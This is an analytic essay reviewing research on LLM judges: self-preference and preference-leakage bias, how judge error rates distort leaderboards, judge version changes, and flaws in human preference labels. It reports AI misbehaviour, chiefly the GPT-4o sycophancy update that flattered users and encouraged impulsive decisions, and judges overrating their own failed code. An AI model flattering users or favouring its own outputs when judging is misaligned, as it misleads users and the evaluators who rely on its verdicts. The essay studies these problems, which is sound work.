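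The 89.6% figure needs care because it appears to average percentage reductions across experiments, and a judge whose excess turned negative counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Those cases offset others where much of the bias remained. On AlpacaEval, the reduction was 87% for Qwen2.5 7B but only 47% for Qwen2.5 32B. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) supplied the quality labels for these open-ended answers, relying on three other language models instead of people. The control could also hide some of the effect of familiarity, because if some of the other models write like the judge, their answers would benefit from it too.

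Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that some models favour their own answers when checking them against a list of yes/no criteria. They tested 12 models as judges. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was whether a program passed a particular test, which the researchers could verify by running it. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to wrongly say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the program than if an unrelated model had. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.8 for Qwen3 235B, which was less likely to make this mistake with its own programs. On IFEval, only two of the 12 judges had a statistically significant bias.

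Pombal and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by grouping the programs according to how well all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but still between 7 and 15 in the three harder ones, so general uncertainty is a poor explanation. But if GPT-5 misinterprets a problem when writing a program, it may repeat the mistake when judging, and the average difficulty for 12 judges would not capture that. Either way, the evaluator would overrate GPT-5, and hiding the author's name would not help.

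Results also differ on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to defend their mistakes. After controlling for uncertainty, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and increased self-preference in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval.

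### Judges that favour their rivals

Most requests to a chatbot have no checkable answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, concentrating on close cases, and their groupings matched this rule for 79.8% of pairs.

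Each model then judged equal pairs that included its own answer, seeing each pair in both orders. Its bias was how often it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written the pair. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had a bias close to zero. *UDA* (2025) also found biases in both directions on Arena-Hard, where judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings.

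Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove the effect of a judge's general taste in style, although they argue that it does. A preference for bullet points, for example, cancels out in the baseline because either of the two answers can be the designated one. But if the judge's own answers contain many bullet points, the preference won't cancel out when the judge compares them with other answers. Also, only GPT-5 and Gemini rated the "equal" answers as equal. Claude may have chosen its rivals' answers because those two models had overrated its own.

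The direction of the bias also depends on the test. Three models appear in both 2026 studies under clearly matching names:

| Judge | Equal-quality chat answers (Yang and colleagues) | Medical answers, points out of 100 (Pombal and colleagues) | Failed programs, ratio (Pombal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.229 | +1.5 | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.152 | −1.1 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.181 | −2.1 | 0.97 |

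A score of 0 means no self-preference in the first two columns of scores, as does a score of 1 in the last. The medical scores come from HealthBench and show how much each judge raised or lowered its own result relative to a majority vote of five judges, after adjusting for how strict the judge was overall. Claude favoured its rivals in chat but favoured itself slightly on medical answers and more clearly on code. Both Gemma models favoured themselves in chat but lowered their own results on medical answers. An evaluator therefore cannot take a judge's self-preference from one study and subtract it from results on another task.

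In the medical results, where no program can check the answers, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more than the majority vote did, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) concludes from the research that most reported self-preference may be due to measurement problems. That seems right for the early figures, but self-preference in the code results remained after controlling for difficulty, and a few points can decide which of two leading models ranks higher.

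### When the judge wrote the training data

A model can also pick up a judge's preferences through training. Developers often train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, and may later use the same strong model as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) tested whether such a judge favours models trained on its answers.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They chose versions of both models without previous instruction training, which might have exposed them to another chatbot's style. The three models that had written the training answers then judged the trained copies against each other in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

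For each student, the researchers took the win rate from its own teacher, subtracted the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student, and divided by the average. The preference leakage score is the mean of the results for the two students. For example, if GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave that student 40%, the average would be 50% and the result would be (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. If Gemini favoured its own student equally, the score for the pair would also be 20%.

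| Teachers and judges | Mistral students, Arena-Hard | Mistral students, AlpacaEval | Qwen students, Arena-Hard | Qwen students, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The largest score, 37.1%, means the two judges disagreed very widely. If they were equally biased and there were no ties, each would give its own student a win rate of about 69%, while the other judge would give that student about 31%. They could not both be right about what people prefer. But the experiment used no human labels for these comparisons, so it doesn't show which judge was further from people's preferences.

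The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama do not prove that these judges were fair. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so if they have similar tastes, both could overrate both students without affecting it. If Deutsch and colleagues are right, a judge will also favour systems whose output merely resembles its favourite.

Li and colleagues found that the bias grew with the share of a student model's training data that came from the judge, and with how closely the judge was related to the model that generated the data. Related models included those from the same family and those trained on each other's outputs. Subjective questions produced more bias than objective ones. The smallest students benefited most, perhaps because they mainly learned the teacher's format and other surface habits. Judges were poor at recognising their students' answers, so familiarity seems a better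 explanation here than recognition. Evaluators can avoid using a chatbot to judge its own answers, but they can't easily exclude systems that learned from that chatbot, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

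## What does a biased judge do to a ranking?

A judge that favours its own answers, or those of models trained on them, may put the wrong system first. Whether it does depends on how large the bias is compared with the real difference between the systems, and on whether the other systems also benefit from the judge's errors.

Suppose an evaluator compares a system with a fixed opponent and leaves out ties. Let w be the system's true win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer its answer. Let a be the share of those wins that the judge also counts as wins, and b the share of the system's losses that the judge wrongly counts as wins. The judge then measures a win rate of

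a · w + b · (1 − w).

For a perfect judge, a = 1 and b = 0, so the formula reduces to w. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that it also applies to win rates. The formula treats the human labels as the truth, as the premise does.

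### Equal and unequal errors

In an invented example, two systems face the same opponent. People prefer the first system's answer in 55% of comparisons and the second system's in 50%. The judge gets 15% of comparisons wrong whichever side people prefer, so a = 0.85 and b = 0.15 for both systems. It measures

0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 53.5%

for the first system and 50% for the second. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3.5. Rearranging the formula as b + (a − b) · w shows why. Equal error rates multiply every gap by a − b, here 0.7, and the order stays the same as long as a is larger than b.

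Equal errors can still lead to wrong decisions when those decisions depend on a fixed threshold. With this judge, a developer who releases only systems with a measured win rate of at least 60% would reject any system with a true win rate below 64.3%.

Now suppose that the judge favours the second system, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.25 for that system only. It measures

0.90 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 57.5%,

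so the second system overtakes the first, which still has 53.5%. To stay ahead, the first system would need a true win rate above 60.7%, even though its rival's is only 50%.

### GPT-4's error rates in a closer contest

Wataoka and colleagues' results for GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers show how far such errors could distort a win rate. GPT-4's recall was 0.945 for its own answers and 0.425 for its rivals'. Noisy votes may explain much of that difference. These recalls give a = 0.945 and b = 1 − 0.425 = 0.575. The table applies both rates to other true win rates, and only the 87.6% row comes from the original data.

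| GPT-4's true win rate | Win rate that GPT-4 measures for itself |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57.5% |
| 30% | 68.6% |
| 50% | 76.0% |
| 87.6% | 89.9% |
| 100% | 94.5% |

At these rates, GPT-4 would rank itself above every rival, even one whose answers people preferred 70% of the time. In the original data, its win rate rose by only 2.3 points because it had already won most of the human votes and had few losses to turn into wins. It counted 160 of its 278 losses as wins and missed 108 of its 1,960 wins, a net gain of 52 in 2,238 comparisons. Against an equal rival, it would lose 1,000 of 2,000 comparisons. It would count 575 of those losses as wins and miss 55 real wins, a net gain of 520.

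A developer who checked this judge on the original data would probably have approved it, because it agreed with people in 88% of comparisons and its measured win rate was close to the human one. But always choosing GPT-4 would have produced 87.6% agreement, and at the same error rates, the judge's agreement would fall to 68.5% if GPT-4 were compared with an equally good system. To find this kind of bias, an evaluator needs to either compare systems of similar quality or measure error rates separately for wins and losses.

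The lower rows of the table are more reliable than the upper ones, because error rates can change with the opponent. A rival that people always preferred would probably be so much better that GPT-4 would choose it more often, and b would fall. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that judges' error rates varied substantially between pairs of newer models. On a leaderboard with many opponents, a and b are therefore averages, and they can change when a new system joins.

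### Why more questions don't help

More comparisons reduce random error, but they don't change a or b. In the example above, the judge measured a win rate of 57.5% for a system whose true rate is 50%. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around 57.5% runs from about 48% to 67%, which includes the true rate. With 1,000 it runs from 54% to 61%, and with 10,000 from 56.5% to 58.5%, both of which exclude the true rate.

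Lee and colleagues simulated this with a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and 1,000 test items. Confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value unless the true rate was near the point where the two kinds of error cancel out, b / (1 − a + b), which is 75% for this judge. The judge overrates systems below that rate and underrates those above it. For GPT-4's error rates the point is 91%, which helps explain why the bias was so hard to see at a true win rate of 87.6%. *Efficient Inference* found both accurate and inaccurate intervals with real judges. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, intervals around the raw win rate nearly always contained the true value when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but never when GPT-4o-mini was.

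Fiedler gives a real example of a confident result in the wrong direction. Two judges graded answers to MMLU-Pro biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge it appeared 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 17.3 points. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, made nearly the same mistake, even though it was grading a model from its own family. The cause was system-specific error. Mistral Large's a − b was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. These questions had correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to judgments of preference.

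An evaluator also cannot find the bias by studying the judge's verdicts more closely. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that evaluators cannot separate a system's quality from the judge's taste in presentation using comparison data alone. If a judge always favors one system's style, its verdicts look the same as if that system were better.

### Leaderboards that changed with the judge

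*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports an early case in which GPT-4, as the judge on Arena-Hard, ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Chatbot Arena's voters ranked it fourth.

The most direct recent test is Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026). They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems, each with a human vote for one side, and had five judges decide each comparison again with the answers shown in both orders. They compared each judge's ranking with the voters' ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so tau also gives the number of pairs that each judge reversed. The last three columns show how many more or fewer points each judge gave a company's systems than the voters did.

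| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs reversed | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |

Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. A company considering only the top four would have included it if it used either judge's ranking, but not if it used the voters'. But judges' errors did not always favour their own company's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 underrated Anthropic's systems, and GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, overrated them by far the most.

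The rankings cover only nine systems, so they are weak evidence of bias. Han and Kim calculated that random disagreements could have produced every judge's tau. The differences between companies are better evidence, because random errors should not consistently help one company and hurt another. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its poor result may not apply to normal use. The study measures how far judges differ from Arena voters, who may not have chosen the better answer. Han and Kim suggest, but did not test, that the larger Claude models matched the votes less closely because they gave more weight to correctness.

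The same study shows that collecting more verdicts doesn't always bring a judge into agreement with the voters. In 23 pairs of systems, the voters' win rate was at least 10 points away from an even split. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and up to 100 verdicts and checked how often each judge favoured the same system as the voters. Haiku and Flash-Lite did so reliably in 22 of the 23 pairs with 25 verdicts. At every sample size tested, Opus failed to do so reliably in 8 pairs, Sonnet in 6 and Luna in 16.

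Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared four judges on ten systems without human labels. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of the pairs of systems in opposite orders, although some of this may have come from a length limit that cut off long answers. Ayyagari also listed 15 results expected from the systems' generations, product tiers and public rankings. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in every repeat of the evaluation, but only 8 held for every judge that assessed them. Rerunning Gemini on Arena-Hard changed about 5% of its verdicts but not which systems were in the top places. An evaluator who only repeats the same judge would therefore get a stable leaderboard and miss most of the disagreement between judges.

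Some reported ranking changes are smaller than they sound. Lee and colleagues ranked the six systems from the MT-Bench study by their win rates on Chatbot Arena. Over 100 random splits of the data, Gemini 3 Flash never reproduced the voters' exact ranking, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 7% of splits, and GPT-4.1 in 86%. But Gemini's average tau was 0.867, the same as for a ranking that reverses one pair of neighbouring systems and orders the other 14 pairs correctly. Similarly, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which counts answers containing hallucinations, two judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first. Gemini itself ranked o3-mini-high first, by 29 answers with hallucinations to 31.

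Other rankings hardly depended on the judge. In *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), three judges from different companies scored the same 1,300 samples, and their rankings correlated at 0.847 or higher. When *Omni-Persona* (2026) replaced its judge, the systems' scores changed more than their main ranking did. By contrast, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that judges ranking marketing ideas typically correlated with human panels at 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often reordered the systems. Marketing ideas have no correct answer, so judges with different preferences have more room to disagree.

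### Does a second judge settle it?

Evaluators without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs in which voters had a statistically significant preference. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant result in 14 pairs and was right in only 7. Requiring either Haiku or Flash-Lite to agree with Luna left 8 results, 7 of them right, and no answer for the other 15 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right in 22 pairs and wrong about the same one, so requiring them to agree with each other did not improve the results.

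A second judge can expose a bad one, but two judges may agree only because they share a bias. A vote among several judges has the same weakness. Verga and colleagues' panel of three smaller models matched Chatbot Arena's ranking better than any single judge they tried, with a tau of 0.78. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of five judges also had a tau of 0.78, but two of the five scored higher on their own.

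### When a new judge looks like progress

Developers who use an LLM judge to track a system over time also sometimes have to replace the judge, for instance when its provider retires the model. In the earlier example, the second system scored 50% with a judge that had 15% error and 57.5% with the judge that favoured it. If the second judge were a newer version of the first, the system would appear to gain 7.5 points without having changed.

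*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave to the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did. A team that scored last year's proposals with the old version and this year's with the new one could easily mistake the increase for better research. Qwen 3.6 was also better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, but its scores were still not comparable with the old version's.

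Mistral Small 3.2 had a more serious problem, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. When the researchers selected the top 30%, 59% of the selection differed from the previous version's. The model's written comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from bad ones. Rewording the prompt partly fixed the scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model reviewed code. Selections also changed by 37% for Qwen and 39% for Gemma, though tied scores and random variation between runs probably account for some of that.

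Newer or larger models also don't always make better judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models on four datasets and found no significant improvement from one release to the next. Among Qwen3 models, moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly helped on two of the datasets. But on another, PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than the smallest (76.9% versus 77.9%).

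The basic precaution is to keep the old answers and score them again with the new judge. Since the answers are the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses this approach to study how to tell changes in a judge from changes in a system. It includes a case where the judge model stays the same but its prompt becomes stricter, so a developer needs to record the prompt as well as the model version.

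The average score can stay the same while the order changes, so comparing averages is not enough. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples. The evaluator first checks whether the new scores have bunched together. If they have, the judge should not be used. If the order has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, everything must be rescored. If only the average has moved, adjusting the scale is enough. The result can depend on which examples are used. Gemma 4 looked clearly stricter than Gemma 3 on the specially chosen examples, but on ordinary proposals the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

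### Which conclusions survive

A biased judge can still rank systems correctly. If it makes the same errors for every system, its ranking is still right. If it favours the weaker of two systems, it reverses their order only when that advantage is larger than the true gap between the systems after the judge's other errors have shrunk it. In the invented example, the favoured system gained 7.5 points, enough to overturn a true lead of up to 10.7 points but not one of 20. A biased judge can also be more useful than a small number of human votes. In Han and Kim's study, the voters needed samples of 50 or more to give a reliable result in 8 of the 23 pairs, whereas Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 in all but one.

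Rankings based on large gaps are therefore the safest, provided the judge is reasonably good at the task. Ayyagari's judges disagreed about the details of the leaderboard but agreed on its broad order. A large gap alone doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right, since GPT-6 Luna was wrong about half of the results it reached in pairs where the voters had a clear preference.

A small gap between systems can also be trusted, but only if the evaluator shows that the judge's error rates are nearly equal for those systems. Failing to detect a difference between the error rates doesn't show this. On math questions, Fiedler found no statistically significant difference between Mistral Large's a − b for Gemma and for Qwen. The two models' accuracies were 0.3 points apart, yet the judge scored Gemma 4.6 points below Qwen, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. His estimates of a − b were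 uncertain by about 10 points in each direction, far too imprecise to support a claim about a gap that small.

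## Is human preference the right standard?

The judge error rates that distort a ranking count every disagreement with a human label as the judge's mistake. But a judge that perfectly matches a flawed label can still mislead the evaluator. The label may be flawed because the voter had no real view, voters disagree for good reasons, voters reward the wrong qualities, or the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on votes.

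### Votes without a view behind them

Survey researchers have known about the first problem for decades. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions again, their answers often had little to do with their earlier ones. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens when people rate chatbots. They say researchers have put much effort into combining ratings but have rarely asked whether the ratings express preferences.

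Ratings with no view behind them, which survey researchers call non-attitudes, differ from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. A constructed preference contains some information, but it can change with the wording. For instance, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate".

Their most striking examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which some people happened to rate the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 such cases, the researchers classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. But they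 selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

For a broader estimate, they compared the scores each person gave to pairs of very similar prompts. Scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless many raters had only a few pairs or the calculation excluded consistent raters, so the 20% figure is safer.

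Suppose people have a settled preference in 70% of comparisons, and in the other 30% they have none but pick the longer answer four times out of five. A judge that matches every settled preference and otherwise picks at random will agree with people 85% of the time. A second judge that also matches every settled preference but otherwise always picks the longer answer will agree with them 94% of the time, and the nine-point gain comes entirely from favoring longer answers as people do.

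The best reply is that choosing between two answers is easier than giving one answer a number. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences. The MT-Bench votes support this, since two voters who each chose a winner agreed 81% of the time, which would be very unlikely if most had no view. Close comparisons are less trustworthy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) measured how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. People's verdicts changed about 33% of the time on complex tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges in the study, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes to judge one pair of similar answers, far longer than a casual voter is likely to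 spend.

### What a majority label throws away

Even people with firm views can disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could give the same rating every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem. If raters understand the question differently, the evaluator should rewrite the instructions. If they want different things, better instructions won't make them agree, and the developer may need to offer different answers to different users.

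Evaluators often reduce such disagreement to a majority label, which treats a 55% majority and a unanimous vote alike. Suppose 55% of users prefer the first system's answer on six out of ten questions, and 90% prefer the second system's answer on the other four. The first system wins 60% of the questions by majority label but only 37% of the individual votes (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10). A judge that agreed with every majority label would still rank the less popular system first.

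A label can also hide uncertainty within one person's mind. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish forced choice, where a rater has to pick one option, from response sets, where a rater marks every option that seems reasonable. Their model of a forced choice is

O = F · (E · θ),

where θ contains the shares of people who hold each set of reasonable options, E describes how often they make mistakes in reporting it, and F describes how they pick a single option from the set. O is the resulting distribution of votes, which is usually all that an evaluator sees.

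In the invented example below, people and two judges decide whether a comment is toxic, and nobody makes mistakes. The judges' percentages are shares of repeated runs. People who find both options reasonable choose "toxic" 10% of the time, while the first judge chooses it 90% of the time.

| Who rates | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice of "toxic" | "Toxic" is at least reasonable |
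|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 35% | 40% | 29% | 65% |
| First judge | 25% | 35% | 40% | 61% | 65% |
| Second judge | 29% | 71% | 0% | 29% | 29% |

The first judge interprets the comment exactly as people do, but an evaluator who compares forced choices will reject that judge and select the second. If the platform's policy is to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, the second judge will wrongly leave this one up.

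The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges selected by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the gap was usually smaller. The paper's underlying model also assumes that all raters make mistakes and resolve doubts in the same way. Still, the problem probably affects chatbot comparisons too. MT-Bench voters could indicate that either answer could win only by choosing a tie, and the voting page included a request to use the tie button sparingly.

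Averaging people's scores can make a judge look better simply because averages are easier to predict. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, had a language model play 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a CEO, and score the same answers. They trained a small model to predict these scores from the scores of ten judges. This model explained about 58% of the variation in the score of one randomly chosen character, and about 70% of the variation in the average of all 14. Simulated characters are not evidence about real groups of people, but averaging would smooth out real differences in much the same way.

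A developer who releases one chatbot for everybody has to settle on one style, and following the majority is a defensible way to choose it. An evaluator who already has several votes per comparison can also keep much of the lost information by reporting what share of people chose each answer. With only one vote, nobody can tell whether the next voter would have agreed.

### When people reward the wrong things

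People can also agree with each other and reward something that does them no good. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo compared people's overall ratings with separate checks for particular faults. The ratings covered most faults fairly well but gave too little weight to factual errors. They also had language models write more or less assertively. Raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers, so asking people directly about accuracy does not remove the bias.

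Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a related problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models trained on human choices sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception over one that corrected it.

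The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT contributed to the problem. Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

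A judge that predicted those users' reactions perfectly would also have favoured the update. Improving its agreement with people would not have helped, because the problem was using their immediate reactions as the standard.

Defenders of human preference can reply that people also exposed the problem. Users complained about the flattery within days, so they disliked it on reflection, and the ratings had captured only their first reaction to single answers. This seems right, and it suggests asking people again after they have acted on an answer or used a system for a while. But it doesn't justify the usual human label, which records that kind of first reaction. A preference for warmth also isn't always a mistake, since someone who is grieving may reasonably prefer a kind answer to a more informative one.

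### Questions with a right answer

A wrong answer to a math problem is still wrong if most people prefer it. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore based their benchmark, *JudgeBench*, on correctness instead of preference. They argue that a judge should first consider whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people would like its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2" because it attempts the question, but "Madrid" is better than both because it is correct.

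To build the benchmark, the researchers took difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, math and programming from existing tests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer from GPT-4o, so a judge has few differences in style to go on. They also removed answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their formatting.

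In 2024, GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did so in 75.4%. A 2025 revision of the paper added o3-mini, which reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. Judges have improved since then. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88, which corresponds to about 94% accuracy if chance agreement is 50%, though the two studies may have scored judges differently.

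Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's early results as hardly better than guessing. To score a point, a judge has to pick the correct answer in both orders, with some allowance for ties. A judge guessing at random would pick correctly both times in only 25% of pairs. The pairs were also unusually hard for GPT-4o because they came from questions that it answered unreliably. When the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

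JudgeBench shows how much an evaluator can miss by measuring only agreement with people. GPT-5.4 would have seemed hardly better as a judge than GPT-4o if they had been compared only on their agreement with the MT-Bench votes.

However, the benchmark's results are for models, so they don't show that people would have chosen the wrong answers. Tan and colleagues do argue plausibly that crowd workers short of time would struggle with such questions. Their order of priorities is also a value judgment. In a travel blog post about Hawaii, many readers would forgive a wrong date more easily than dull writing. And correctness need not conflict with preference, because most people who ask a math question want the right answer and would choose it if they could recognise it. On this view, the standard is what people would prefer if they knew the relevant facts, which is attractive but isn't what ordinary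 votes measure.

### Why safety verdicts need a written standard

The person who votes on a dangerous answer may not be the person it harms. Someone who wants instructions for sabotage will prefer the chatbot that provides them, so the user's preference cannot be the standard. Asking uninvolved people to rate harm avoids this conflict of interest, but their ratings can be unstable.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language.

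The majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful depends heavily on whose ratings the evaluator keeps. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by an average of 13 points. The scale may partly explain this link, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove people with a more permissive view.

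The evaluator must also decide what share of raters must object before an answer counts as unsafe. Guerdan and colleagues call this cutoff a policy decision. If 40% of raters consider an answer toxic, a system with a 30% cutoff will block it and one with a 50% cutoff will allow it. The cutoff also determines what share of a chatbot's answers the evaluator reports as toxic. More human labels would make the 40% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which cutoff is right.

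A written standard makes these choices explicit, so other people can criticise them. It can state which harms count, who needs protection and what to do in doubtful cases. It may also make the judge more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had judges write their own criteria before comparing answers, the rate at which verdicts changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%. But consistent criteria can still be bad, and a judge may not follow the criteria it receives, as Alloula and colleagues found when they redefined "unsafe". People still need to write the standard and check whether the judge applies it.

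### Did GPT-4 correct people or persuade them?

If human labels can be wrong, a judge that disagrees with them should sometimes be right. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench voters who saw GPT-4's argument against their vote called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. If both figures cover the same cases, voters found the argument reasonable but kept their vote in 41% of them.

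On the favourable reading, GPT-4's explanations contained relevant information that the voters had missed. In the researchers' example, the user wants headlines about bio-energy that also deal with its ethical problems, and GPT-4's explanation says that only one of the two answers mentions ethics. Anyone can check that, and a voter who changes their mind because of it is better informed. The fact that 41% kept their choice also suggests that people did not simply defer to GPT-4.

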